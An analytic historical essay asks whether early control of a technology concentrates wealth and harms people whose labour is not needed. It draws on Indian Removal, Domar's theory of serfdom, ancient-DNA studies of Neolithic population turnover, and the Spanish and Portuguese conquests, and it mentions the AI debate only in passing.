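# Early control of new technology and the fate of people who were not needed, from the first farmers to advanced AI

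## The question, and what makes a population "surplus"

In the 1830s the United States government moved about eighty thousand Native Americans west across the Mississippi River. The historians Lee and Saunt describe how the South changed from a region of Native family farms to one of cotton plantations, where planters forced enslaved people to work. The cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of the fibre, had made slave-grown cotton far more profitable.

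Two general claims rest on cases like this one. The first is that whoever controls a technology early ends up with more of the land, trade or income. The second is that people fare badly when those in power do not need their labour. Historians, economists and geneticists have argued over such cases, from the first farmers to today's oil states. Both claims also appear in the debate about advanced AI, where a company, a government or an AI system takes the place of the planters.

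Either claim can be true without the other. A group can grow rich from a new technology without putting anyone out of work, and people can lose their livelihoods to a machine that everybody owns. The cotton South fits the claim about concentration, since land passed to people who had capital and the army behind them. It fits the claim about surplus people less neatly, because planters needed plenty of labour. Native farmers lost their land anyway, and it seems to have mattered a good deal that planters could force enslaved people to do the work.

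### Terms and outcomes

An early holder is a group that has a technology in usable quantity before its rivals or neighbours do. Quantity matters because a chief with three muskets and no powder can't fight with them. The lead is the time when the early holder has the technology and the others do not. Diffusion, the spread of the technology to those who lacked it, ends the lead but does not undo what happened during it. For example, land taken during a short lead rarely goes back to its owners when they get guns of their own.

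A surplus population consists of people whose labour those in power do not need. This is a judgement that others make about them, not an inherent trait. A family that feeds itself from its own fields needs its own labour, but it becomes surplus to a landlord who wants to graze sheep there. It might stop being surplus to him if the price of wool collapses. Any use of the term therefore needs to specify to whom the population is surplus and for what purpose.

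In *To Make Live or Let Die*, the anthropologist Tania Li (2009) describes a modern case in rural Asia, where a new round of enclosures has cut large numbers of people off from land and no factory jobs have appeared to employ them. She calls them surplus to the needs of capital and doubts that anyone could plausibly describe them as a labour reserve. An employer has a selfish reason to keep a reserve alive, since he may want to hire from it next year. That reason doesn't apply to people nobody expects to hire, and Li asks: "Who, then, would act to keep these people alive, and why would they act?"

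History offers more than one answer. Five outcomes cover most of what has happened to people in the way of an early holder:

- Absorption: the group joins the new economy or society and lives from it.
- Coerced labour: those in power keep people in place and make them work for the early holder.
- Displacement: the early holder drives people from their land or livelihood but does not kill them as a group.
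- Elimination: the early holder destroys the group as a group, by killing, starvation or forced dissolution.
- Provision: people whose labour nobody needs receive support all the same, out of taxes, rents or relief.

These outcomes can overlap. Many people die during a displacement, and one people can go through three of the five outcomes in a century. Elimination also includes more than killing. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, writes about colonisation in which newcomers come to stay and want the land more than the inhabitants' labour. He finds a "logic of elimination" in it, which has at times turned into genocide, but he distinguishes the two. Settlers can also dissolve a native society while many of its members survive.

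### A sum for keeping or removing people

Simple arithmetic helps show why an early holder might force one group to work and drive another away. It is only an illustration. We lack good measurements of these quantities for most of the historical cases, and governors need not have calculated them.

Take a group living on land that an early holder is able to control. If the early holder keeps the group in place and makes it work, the yearly gain is

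p − m − g

where p is the group's product, m is its upkeep and g is the cost of guarding it. If the early holder removes the group, the yearly gain is

r − k

where r is the rent of the emptied land and k is the cost of removal. (An expulsion happens once and rent comes in every year, so k has to stand for a yearly share of the cost, spread over the years in which the land pays.)

Let p = 12, m = 8, g = 1, r = 6 and k = 5. Keeping the group yields 12 − 8 − 1 = 3 and removing it yields 6 − 5 = 1, so the early holder keeps it. Now suppose that new weapons cut k to 1 and a new use of the land raises r to 9. Removing the group then yields 9 − 1 = 8, while keeping it still yields 3. The group has become surplus because the land has a more valuable use and the group is easier to remove, even though its members produce and eat as much as before and are no harder to guard.

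Either change alone would have reversed the ranking of the two choices, since they began only 2 apart. The table shows these cases and two more.

| Situation | p | m | g | r | k | Keeping yields | Removal yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| New weapons | 12 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| New use of the land | 12 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| New weapons and new use | 12 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
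| Crop that needs these workers | 18 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Machine that replaces them | 8 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 | −1 | 1 |

A weapon can change both k, the cost of driving others out, and g, the cost of guarding them. Guns lower both, and where they lower g by more than k, they favour forced labour over expulsion. A crop can change p and r, and also m if it is a cheap food. Which of these changes most depends on who can grow it. Cotton raised r for the planters because they could bring in enslaved people to work the emptied land. If they could have used only the local inhabitants, cotton would have raised p instead. A machine can lower p by doing the group's work, or raise it by removing a bottleneck at a later stage of production, as the cotton gin did for people picking cotton. It can also raise r by letting a few people work land that used to need many.

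The difference p − m is central to an older theory by the economist Evsey Domar. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969) tries to explain why Russian peasants, who were free before 1550, were serfs a hundred years later, in a country with land to spare. Domar argued that the spare land helped cause serfdom. Where anyone can start a farm, a hired man will not work for less than he could make on his own, so nothing is left for the landowner. The landowner can live off the peasants only if the government forbids them to leave, and he can then take most of what they produce above subsistence. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, although any two of them can.

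Domar also argued that an owner would prefer free workers to slaves only if a free worker's extra output exceeded the extra cost of paying him. Suppose a free worker produces 14 and earns a wage of 12, which leaves his employer 2. The coerced worker in the table's first row leaves 3, so coercion continues even though free labour is more productive. Technical progress tends to raise both the free worker's output and his wage, so Domar saw no reason to expect progress alone to end slavery. His two examples point in opposite directions. Whitney's cotton gin made slavery more profitable, while a switch from crops to sheep in medieval England might have created a surplus of workers.

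One of Domar's results weakens the gloomier claim about unneeded people. As population grows on a fixed amount of land, each additional worker adds less to output, until he adds barely more than the food he eats. Owning him is then hardly more profitable than hiring him. Domar thought that serfs in such a society become free "provided they stay poor", and the landowners live on rent. So even when labour loses nearly all its scarcity value, people can stay on the land in poverty without being driven off. The two-line sum leaves out this possibility because it doesn't include the rent that landowners can charge people who stay as tenants.

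There is some statistical evidence for the violent end of the scale. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models the decision to commit mass killings and tests the model on data for countries and ethnic groups. It predicts that killings are most likely where natural resources bring in large rents (high r) and labour is unproductive (low p). The tests supported the role of oil, gas and diamonds. The variables p, m, g, r and k do not include the model's other two conditions, a polarised society and institutions that constrain how the rents are shared.

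Governments have provided for such groups even though this arithmetic makes provision look like a mistake. If p falls to zero, supporting the group costs 8 a year and brings in nothing. The arithmetic must therefore leave out something that influences governments' decisions.

### What the sum leaves out

It treats the early holder as a single person who pays the costs and keeps the gains. In the removals of the 1830s, taxpayers carried k, while much of r went to planters and to the northern investors who had put up the money. According to *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a review of Saunt's book, the federal government budgeted $500,000 for removal and spent about $75 million, or 150 times as much. Federal receipts from land sales rose from $1.5 million in 1829 to $14.8 million in 1835, according to figures that Money Talks News' *How America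 Got Debt-Free in 1834* repeats from Quartz. The bill for removal was about five times the 1835 receipts, though those receipts are a poor stand-in for r because they include speculation and leave out what the buyers later earned. Saunt (2019), in *Financing Dispossession*, notes that the South dominated world cotton production for some five decades. A policy can lose money for the treasury and still go ahead if the winners have enough influence and the cost estimate is wrong enough.

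This calculation leaves out belief. A ruler may remove a people at a loss because he thinks they have no place in his nation, or refuse to kill for profit because he thinks killing is a sin. The calculation also leaves out law, which can change every term. Lee and Saunt recount that three southern senators worked out over the winter of 1826–27 that state law could be used to compel Native people to leave, which made removal easier. A law that protected title to land would have made it harder. Disease kills people whom nobody has decided to kill, and it can empty a country before anyone considers whether to keep or remove its people.

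Probably the most serious gap is that the group in the model does nothing. Real people run away, bargain, find allies, vote if they can, and fight. The Creeks, one of the peoples the government removed, refused to sell, appealed to President Jackson and eventually took up arms. One could add all this to the model by raising g or k, but that would treat other people's decisions as the early holder's expenses.

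Domar's theory does not account well for what happened in England after the Black Death. The plague arrived in 1348 and made labour scarce, which by his reasoning should have tempted landowners to bring serfdom back, but it did not return. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* reports the explanation of Postan, and later North and Thomas, that serfdom declined because vacant holdings gave peasants somewhere else to go. Scarcity gave landowners more reason to coerce peasants, but it also made coercion harder. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little use here and turned to politics, suggesting that landowners who had lost many peasants wanted free movement while those who had lost few did not, so the class could not act together. He had conceded from the start that his model left out government action. Still, when Klein and Ogilvie tested the theory on serfdom in Bohemia, they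 found that economic fundamentals did help to shape the institution, along with politics and other factors.

### Why a technology at the scene may not be the cause

Conquerors often have better weapons than the conquered, but they also often have more people, more money, a more organised state and a longer history of living with certain diseases. Any of these might have been enough. Causation can also run the other way, when a state that already intends to conquer its neighbours buys guns to do it. And the cases that come to mind are the successes, because expeditions that had guns and failed leave less of a trace.

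*Raid or Trade* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) treats relations between Native Americans and settlers as a choice between taking land by force and bargaining for it. According to its counts, as reported in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The proposed explanation is a standing army. Settlers who had to do their own fighting had reason to bargain peacefully, but once the government supplied soldiers, fighting demanded less of the people who wanted the land. On this account, k, in the terms used above, fell without any new weapon. Rifles also improved in those years, so a reader who knew only the two trends might well attribute the change to better rifles.

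That explanation has weaknesses. Reason dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, but The American Conservative, which gives the same explanation, puts the important change after the Civil War. The American Conservative also says that the nomadic peoples of the Plains found it harder to enforce claims to land, which made bargaining harder whatever the army did. Treaties were not always bargains, either. In the 1830s, when treaties outnumbered battles, American troops drove the Cherokees out at bayonet point.

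Better evidence would come from comparison with places where the technology arrived and no conquest followed, with conquests by people who lacked it, and with cases where the outcome changed soon after it arrived or soon after the other side got it too. It also helps to ask exactly what the technology is supposed to have caused. Saunt grants that someone could argue the dispossession would have happened without the stocks and bonds that paid for removal, but he is sure that it would have gone very differently, with different losses of life and property for Native people. A gun or a crop may likewise determine how fast a conquest goes and how many people survive it, even where the conquerors would have come anyway.

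## Farmers, herders and the foragers they replaced, about 7000 to 2000 BCE

Farming is probably the earliest technology for which anyone can measure what became of the people who lacked it. People in southwest Asia began to grow crops and keep livestock about 11,000 years ago. Farmers of Anatolian descent then moved into Europe, where everyone had lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. They reached the Balkans by about 6750 BCE and Denmark by about 3950 BCE. Around 3000 BCE, herders of the Yamnaya culture began a second migration from the steppe north of the Black Sea. Archaeologists disagreed for generations about whether farming and later pottery styles spread because people moved or because neighbours copied one another. DNA from old bones and teeth has settled much of that dispute but has not shown how the earlier inhabitants disappeared.

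### How DNA measures replacement

Geneticists describe an ancient person as a mixture of older populations and estimate how much came from each. Take one position in the genome where 80% of foragers' copies carry a certain variant and only 20% of farmers' copies do. If a later population has a share w of forager ancestry, the variant should turn up in it at a rate of

0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w

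An observed rate of 35% gives w = 0.25, or a quarter forager ancestry. A single position is weak evidence because variants also become common or rare by chance, so researchers estimate the ancestry shares from hundreds of thousands of positions together. They repeat this for skeletons from different periods in the same area to see how much of the local ancestry remained.

The answer depends on the choice of source populations. A farmer in Denmark may have inherited a quarter of his ancestry from foragers whom his forebears met in central Europe, so that quarter is not evidence of marriages with Danish foragers. Two small parts of the genome help show who married whom. Sons get their Y chromosome from their father and all children get their mitochondrial DNA from their mother, so a mismatch between the origins of the two suggests that mostly men or mostly women joined a community from outside.

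A "90% replacement" therefore means that nine tenths of the later population's ancestors were living somewhere else when the newcomers set out. It is not a death rate, because the same number could result from a massacre, an epidemic, or a few centuries in which one group raised more children than the other.

### Denmark, replaced twice

The most detailed local record comes from Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*. They sequenced the genomes of 100 people who lived in Denmark at different times over some 7,300 years, and compared their ancestry with chemical traces of diet in the bones and with pollen from a lake bed. From about 8500 to 3950 BCE the foragers of Denmark stayed genetically uniform, although they changed their tools several times and took up pottery. Then people with Anatolian ancestry arrived.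 Soon people got their protein from the land instead of the sea, and the old forest began to shrink.

These farmers had 10–35% forager ancestry, which is high for Europe, but they had brought most of it with them. Only some had any ancestry from Denmark's own foragers, and it made up less than about 10% of their total. This local ancestry appears mainly in people who lived after about 3450 BCE, which suggests that a few forager groups survived for a long time and married into farming families late.

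The farmers' descendants kept Denmark for about a thousand years. Steppe ancestry appears in skeletons from about 2650 BCE. The burial customs associated with it appear about two centuries earlier in western Denmark, where the soil has preserved no skeletons from that first phase. Allentoft and colleagues estimate that the later population took 60–85% of its ancestry from the steppe and only 3–18% from local Scandinavian farmers. The chemical traces of diet did not visibly change this time. The newcomers opened up more permanent pasture, but the people they replaced already had crops and cattle, so any technological lead was much smaller than the farmers' lead over foragers.

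Even with that larger lead, farmers did not replace foragers quickly. They lived south of the Baltic for more than a millennium before farming entered Denmark. During that time, the foragers got axes from them and went on fishing. The coast may have fed so many foragers that newcomers found no room, and the foragers may have known how to defend their territory, but Allentoft and colleagues call the delay a mystery. They also leave the end of the last foraging culture unexplained: "We do not know how the Mesolithic Ertebølle population disappeared."

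Dragsholm Man, who lived at some point between about 4000 and 3700 BCE, had forager ancestry but ate a farmer's diet and was buried with farmers' goods. He is one example of absorption into farming society, and there may have been many more people like him who left few descendants or no bones.

### Where the foragers stayed

In a companion paper, *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia*, Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 317 people, including the hundred from Denmark, and analysed them with published genomes, for a total of more than 1,600. They found a genetic boundary running from the Black Sea to the Baltic. West of it, farmers' ancestry became dominant, and farmers rarely derived more than 10% of their ancestry from foragers. Early farmers in Portugal were an exception at 27–43%, while in Britain foragers seem to have contributed almost no ancestry.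 East of the boundary, local forager ancestry prevailed until about 3000 BCE.

The lower Dnipro valley in Ukraine lies on the eastern side. Mattila, Svensson and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow*, compared 56 people from there, Poland and Romania. In Poland and Romania, the arrival of farming brought a clear genetic break. In the Dnipro valley, the most recent person in the series, from about 4300 BCE, was still genetically similar to the earliest, who had lived more than 4,000 years before. Genetic diversity, a rough guide to population size, also hardly changed. For roughly the first two thousand of those years there were no farmers anywhere near, so this continuity doesn't show four thousand years of resistance to them. But the valley's people then lived on the same continent as farmers for more than two thousand years, fishing and making pottery, without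 farmer ancestry largely replacing their own.

The wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, in today's Netherlands and Belgium, were an exception within the farmers' half of Europe. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, found that communities there kept about 50% forager ancestry some three thousand years longer than most of Europe. All 43 men tested from the earlier part of this period had forager Y chromosomes, but 50 of 71 mitochondrial lineages came from farmers. So farmers' daughters had joined forager communities, and probably brought knowledge of crops and livestock with them. People there grew some of their food and continued to hunt and fish for the rest.

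There was time for diffusion in such places. Foragers could live well on wild food in the wetlands, which were poorly suited to central European farming. Farmers therefore had less to gain from taking the land, and foragers had less need to give up their old life. In the earlier arithmetic, r, the rent of the emptied land, was low for a farmer. This explanation fits the map fairly well, though nobody has tested it against the alternatives.

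### Britain and the Bell Beakers

The best-known replacement took place in Britain after about 2450 BCE, when people began to bury their dead singly with bell-shaped pots called beakers. *The Beaker phenomenon and the genomic transformation of northwest Europe* (2018) drew on 400 genomes, 226 of them from people whose graves held such objects. Beaker users in Iberia and central Europe shared little ancestry, so the style spread between those regions mainly by imitation. In Britain it came with migrants who replaced about 90% of the gene pool within a few hundred years.

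Archaeologists objected that rich immigrants with showy graves might be overrepresented in the sample. Armit and Reich, who had both worked on the earlier study, replied in *The return of the Beaker Folk?* (2021) that a small elite would have mixed into the local population over the following centuries and the old ancestry would have come back, but it did not. Women as well as men had come from the continent, which makes the change hard to attribute to a few chiefs with many children.

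That reply seems stronger on the size of the change than on its speed. Late Neolithic Britons mostly cremated their dead, which destroys DNA, or disposed of them in ways that left no bones. Locals who kept these customs could have lived beside the newcomers for centuries without appearing in the DNA samples. Armit and Reich therefore allow for either a fast colonisation between about 2450 and 2100 BCE or a slow migration that may have begun around 2700 and ended as late as 2000.

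Recent work has, if anything, raised the estimate. The newcomers had some farmer ancestry, and the 2018 data could not show whether they had acquired it in Britain. Olalde and colleagues traced it to the Rhine-Meuse wetlands, whose people can be identified by their unusually high share of forager ancestry. Their models account for the main group of British Beaker users without any ancestry from British farmers. They put the replacement at 90–100%, with at most 8% local ancestry left by the Early Bronze Age.

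Vuković, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2026), in *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers*, studied 30 people from southwestern England and place the turnover between 3100 and 2550 BCE. The range is wide because their sample includes nobody from the centuries in between. Their earliest newcomer is a woman who died between 2622 and 2467 BCE and lay in a Neolithic barrow with a beaker. If her burial is as old as her bones, it slightly supports the slower account. Some later individuals might have local ancestry, but the error margins include zero. *Ancient DNA at the edge of the world* documents a large replacement in Orkney, though Neolithic male lines survived there into the Bronze Age.

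### Replacement without killing

Differences in growth can do a great deal over a few centuries. Suppose a district holds 95 foragers and 5 farmers, the foragers' number stays constant, and the farmers' number grows by 1% a year. After t years the farmers' share is

5 × 1.01^t / (5 × 1.01^t + 95)

| Years | Farmers | Foragers | Farmers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 100 | 14 | 95 | 12% |
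| 200 | 37 | 95 | 28% |
| 300 | 99 | 95 | 51% |
| 400 | 268 | 95 | 74% |
| 500 | 724 | 95 | 88% |

No forager dies early in this example, yet a geneticist who sampled the district at the end would report that nearly nine tenths of the population had been replaced. The shares depend only on the 1% gap between the two growth rates, so they are the same whether both groups grow or both shrink.

The example assumes that the land can feed 819 people where it used to feed 100. If it can still feed only 100, the shares are the same, but the foragers fall from 95 to about 12. Over twenty generations of 25 years, each generation would be a tenth smaller than the last. Such a decline could happen without any massacre if families lost their best fishing places and raised fewer children, though it would hardly have felt peaceful to them.

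With a 1% gap in annual growth, farmers who start at 5% of the population need about 517 years to reach 90%. Denmark's foragers seem to have faded faster than that, since known individuals with full local ancestry lived on for decades, perhaps centuries, after the first farmers. A 2% gap would cut the time to 260 years, and a larger first wave might do the same. In Britain, newcomers with a 1% gap would have had to start as about a quarter of the population to reach 92% in 350 years, or as 12% to reach it in 450 years. Since nobody knows the starting share, growth alone could account for the British turnover, but the genetic data can neither confirm nor exclude this.

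### Violence, plague and marriage

Neolithic Europe was violent. At Talheim in southern Germany, around 5000 BCE, attackers killed 34 people and threw them into a pit, but the wounds match the stone tools of other farmers, so the grave is not evidence of a war against foragers. At Koszyce in Poland, someone killed fifteen members of an extended farming family around 2800 BCE, when people with steppe ancestry were moving into the region. Nobody has identified the killers. In Britain, Armit and Reich find no mass graves, battle sites or rise in injuries during the Beaker period. This is weaker evidence of peace than it would otherwise be, because the funeral customs that destroyed the locals' DNA would also have destroyed any trace of their wounds.

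Plague might have made the second migration easier. Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers*, looked for traces of disease in 108 people from Scandinavian tombs, nearly all of them farmers who lived between about 3250 and 2950 BCE. They found the plague bacterium in 18 (17%). In one large family, it struck three times within about 120 years. The last known members of one branch of that family died with near-identical strains in their teeth, which is roughly what we would expect from a deadly outbreak.

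There are good reasons to doubt that plague emptied the country. These strains lacked a gene that lets the bacterium survive in fleas, so the disease was probably not bubonic. The ages of the dead do not suggest a catastrophe, and people were still there to bury them in the tomb. A related form of plague later circulated across Eurasia for two thousand years without visibly reducing Bronze Age populations. However, tests miss many victims, so more than 17% may have had the disease. Seersholm and colleagues call plague a possible contributing factor, which seems about as much as the evidence supports.

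Foragers in Latvia and farmers in Sweden both had plague before steppe people reached Scandinavia. The disease therefore did not first arrive with these migrants, whereas the later epidemics in the Americas came with the conquerors.

Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026), in *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, sequenced 132 people from a tomb at Bury, north of Paris, which was used in two periods separated by a gap around 3000 BCE. The two groups were largely unrelated. Over 80% of the second group's ancestry came from Iberian farmers, who had been spreading north through France. During the gap, forest grew back over the region's fields. Plague turned up in only 3 of 74 people from the first period, and not in the last generations of the family buried there, although the ages of the dead point to a possible disaster. Seersholm and colleagues suggest that a widespread decline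 left room for Iberian farmers to move in from one side and steppe people from the other.

This case is hard to reconcile with any theory that ties replacement to better technology, since farmers were replacing farmers. Britain may have been similar. Burnt grain became scarce there after about 3350 BCE and scarcer still after 2850, and woodland returned. There may have been few people to resist the Beaker users when they arrived, and the newcomers' advantage was perhaps mostly their numbers.

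Marriage between locals and newcomers accounts for the Rhine-Meuse wetlands and for a woman in one of the Swedish tombs who had one forager and one farmer parent, but these are exceptions. If such marriages had been common everywhere, much more local ancestry would have survived. Where it fell to a few per cent, either the two groups rarely had children together or few locals were left to marry. Researchers cannot tell from the genomes which of these happened, how many people were involved, or what their motives were. People also pass on more than ancestry. Beaker users, for example, went on altering Stonehenge and other monuments of the people they replaced.

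### Why grain could feed a ruler

The turnovers changed who lived on the land, but within farming societies there was also the question of who got the harvest. In *The Origin of the State* (2022), the economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali reject the older view that better yields gave farmers more food than they needed and that the extra fed chiefs, priests and soldiers. They argue that when yields rise, population grows until the extra food is gone, so productive land leaves no lasting surplus. A robber or a ruler doesn't need a surplus, because he can take grain that the farmer's own children were going to eat, provided he can carry the crop off.

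Cereals are easy to take from the farmers who grow them. They ripen together, so a tax collector or raider knows when to come, and farmers must then store them for most of a year. Cassava, a tropical root, is harder to take because it can stay in the ground for a year or more while the family digs up what it needs, and it rots within days of harvest. Dry grain is also lighter to carry. At 2,000 kilocalories a day, one person's food for a year weighs a little over 200 kg as wheat and about 450 kg as fresh cassava.

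According to the theory's second step, people with full granaries attract bandits and will put up with a ruler who takes a share and keeps the bandits away. Where roots yield nearly as much as cereals, farmers can protect themselves by growing roots instead, so on this theory no state forms.

To test this, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali used a large database of societies described by anthropologists. Cereal growers tended to have more layers of authority above the village. Rulers may have pushed their subjects into growing grain, which would produce the same pattern, so the test uses the crops that soil and climate favour rather than what people planted. Hierarchy tended to be greater where cereals had a larger advantage over roots, while productive land in general had no similar effect. After 1492, maize, potatoes and cassava spread to new continents and changed that advantage by different amounts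 in different places. Hierarchy later shifted in the direction the theory predicts.

There are counterexamples, such as Hawaii, where chiefs lived off growers of taro and sweet potato, both root crops. The Incas stored freeze-dried potatoes as well as maize, though this weakens the distinction between grain and roots more than the argument about storage. Another weakness is that most societies in the database were described in the last two centuries, when neighbouring states and colonial governments had already changed many of them. James Scott, in *Against the Grain* (2017), also stresses how easy grain is to tax, but he treats grain as a condition for early states that was not enough to produce one. David Graeber and David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), go further and deny that farming regularly led to rulers, since people cultivated crops for thousands of years without rulers.

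The tombs support part of that last objection. The Swedish farmers laid the skull of a family's founder under a limestone slab. In the later burials at Bury, one male line runs through four generations with two brothers in each, and only one of each pair had descendants in the grave. Some kind of status probably passed from father to son. But these people came from a long line of cereal growers, and nothing in their graves suggests that anyone collected taxes. In Mesopotamia, about five thousand years passed between the first grain fields and the first states.

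## The Iberian conquests, 1492 to 1650

By 1500 the Aztec rulers of central Mexico and the Incas of Peru governed millions of farmers who owed them goods or labour. Spanish expeditions of a few hundred men overthrew the Aztec empire in 1521 and took the Inca capital in 1533. These conquests have become the standard example of a few people with better technology defeating many, and have lately been used in arguments about AI too. Guns did not bring the Portuguese similar conquests in India. They arrived in 1498 and soon had more guns there than Hernán Cortés ever had in Mexico, but a century later they held little more than a string of ports.

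### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519 with eleven ships, about 500 soldiers and sixteen horses. Ships gave him an advantage before any fighting began, because no Mexican ruler could reach Cuba. The people of Cempoala, a town near the coast, joined him because they resented paying tribute to the Aztecs. In September he fought Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had never conquered. Horses and steel swords kept his small force alive there, but they did not make it invincible. According to HistoryNet, obsidian blades were sharper than steel, though they could only slash, and warriors in one battle reportedly beheaded two horses with a single stroke each. Tlaxcala's leaders then decided to use the Spaniards against the Aztecs.

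In November Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city joined to the shore by causeways. He came as a guest and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage, so weapons played little part at this stage. The following spring he went back to the coast, where he defeated a Spanish force that had come to arrest him and took over most of its men. While he was away, his garrison massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city revolted. A letter in Fitch (2004), *Cortes Learns of Revolt in Tenochtitlan*, describes attackers on all sides, setting fires and digging mines.

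Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan with more than a thousand Spaniards, his largest force so far. But on the night of 30 June 1520 the inhabitants drove him out along a causeway, killing hundreds of Spaniards and even more of their Tlaxcalan allies. Horses and cannon were of little use on a narrow road with water on both sides.

Two things changed before Cortés came back. One was smallpox, which reached Mexico in 1520. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) puts the death toll at an estimated 30–50% of the population. The disease weakened both sides, killing Moctezuma's successor as well as some of Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies. Most Spaniards had probably survived it as children. Cortés gained influence by helping to choose new rulers for allied towns whose leaders had died.

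The other change was a fleet of thirteen brigantines, small sailing vessels that could also be rowed, which Cortes reports in *Letters of Cortes* that he began to build. According to the American Historical Association's *Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon*, the Tlaxcalans carried them overland in pieces. Steel tools, rigging and shipwrights' skills came from Europe, while most of the labour and food came from Tlaxcala.

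In May 1521 Cortés mustered nearly 900 Spaniards, including 90 horsemen, and 18 cannon with only 1,000 pounds of powder. These figures come from an old popular account, *Montezuma's City Destroyed*, which puts his local allies at 70,000 at the outset and at times above 200,000. That would be about 80 to 220 allies for every Spaniard. Such totals are guesses, and conquistadors had reasons to exaggerate how many enemies they faced and to say little about their allies.

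The brigantines broke up the Aztec canoe fleets and protected the men on the causeways. Cortés kept seven brigantines and sent three to each of two other divisions, according to Fitch (2004), *Cortes Decides to Destroy Tenochtitlan*. Cortés wrote that he had 200 Spanish infantry on his own causeway, of whom only 25 were archers or musketeers (letter in the American Historical Association's *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan*). At least 175 of them therefore fought without a gun.

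The siege could still have failed. In one victory the Aztecs killed 35 or 40 Spaniards and more than a thousand of their allies, at least 25 allies for each Spaniard, and captured a field gun and many muskets and crossbows (Cortés's account, in Fitch (2004), *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards*). Allegiances also shifted during the fighting. Some allies at Coyoacan defected to the city, while Xochimilco and several Otomí villages, until then Aztec subjects, offered Cortés their services, as he relates in Fitch (2004), *Cortes Wins New Indian Allies*.

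By then the besiegers had cut off maize, meat and water. The defenders refused to surrender, and Cortés decided to destroy the city, which he described in a letter as the most beautiful object in the world (Fitch, 2004, *Cortes Tries to Take Tenochtitlan*). It fell on 13 August 1521. The brigantines were probably the most important European technology in the siege, since without them canoes could have kept bringing food to the island. But the blockade also needed people to hold the shore, and nearly all of them were Mesoamericans.

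### Peru, 1532 to 1572

An epidemic, probably smallpox, reached the Inca empire in the late 1520s, ahead of the Spaniards. It seems to have killed the emperor Huayna Capac, whose sons Huáscar and Atahualpa then fought each other in a civil war. Atahualpa had just won when Francisco Pizarro marched inland in 1532 with 168 men and 67 horses (Subrahmanyam and Parker 2008, *Arms and the Asian*).

Atahualpa and the Spaniards met at Cajamarca in November. He had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby, but he entered the town square with perhaps 5,000 or 6,000 attendants, few of them armed for battle. The Spaniards were hiding in the surrounding buildings. They fired their few guns, charged on horseback and cut down people who could not get out. They killed thousands, mostly with steel weapons and horses, captured Atahualpa and lost nobody. The guns mainly caused panic.

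Cajamarca is the strongest evidence that local allies do not fully explain the conquests, because Pizarro had almost none in the square. Allies became important once he held the emperor, Atahualpa. Atahualpa ordered his subjects to collect a ransom in gold and silver, and the months this took gave Spanish reinforcements time to arrive. Pizarro executed him in July 1533. Huáscar's supporters and peoples whom the Incas had conquered, such as the Huanca and the Cañari, then helped the Spaniards reach Cuzco, the capital.

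In 1536 Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had installed as a puppet ruler, besieged Cuzco with tens of thousands of soldiers. About 190 Spaniards and their Andean allies held out for most of a year. Manco's forces learned how to fight cavalry and killed almost 200 Spaniards in relief columns, mostly by trapping them in gorges and rolling boulders onto them. They also captured horses and guns and began to use them, but they could not make guns or gunpowder. On flat ground near Lima, horsemen still broke an Inca attack, and ships kept bringing more Spaniards. Manco withdrew to the forests of Vilcabamba, where an Inca state survived until 1572.

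### Ports without an empire on land

The Portuguese had their clearest military advantage at sea. In 1502 eighteen of their ships met about ninety Indian ships off the Malabar Coast of southwest India. The Portuguese commander told his ships to sail in a line and fire as they passed, then turn and do it again. His five caravels carried twenty guns each, according to a description that Subrahmanyam and Parker quote. The Indian ships' guns were too small to damage a hull. The Portuguese sank several ships and escaped almost unharmed.

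That lead was short. In 1508, at Chaul, a fleet from Egypt and Gujarat defeated the Portuguese, who were running out of gunpowder. A shot from a large gun hit the Portuguese commander's ship at the waterline and sank it. The Portuguese won the next year at Diu. Subrahmanyam and Parker argue that they won for a tactical reason, that the Egyptians' allies abandoned them, and that the two sides' technology did not differ much.

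Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed the Portuguese possessions from 1509 to 1515, set out to control trade from a few fortified harbours. He took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, but failed to take Aden. Attackers and defenders both used artillery at Goa. By 1513 he was telling his king that Goa made better iron guns than Germany. Perhaps 5,000 European renegades were working for local rulers by 1600. In the 1630s an English merchant saw farmers in the Ganges valley ploughing with guns beside them.

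The Portuguese were far weaker on land. The Mughals, who ruled most of northern India, defeated them at Hughli in 1632. European-style fortresses usually withstood attack, so the Portuguese could keep a harbour even where they could not have ruled the country behind it. In *Reassessing Portuguese Military Superiority in Asia in the Sixteenth Century*, De Jesus criticises historians for inferring a general superiority from naval gunnery and neglecting the fighting on land.

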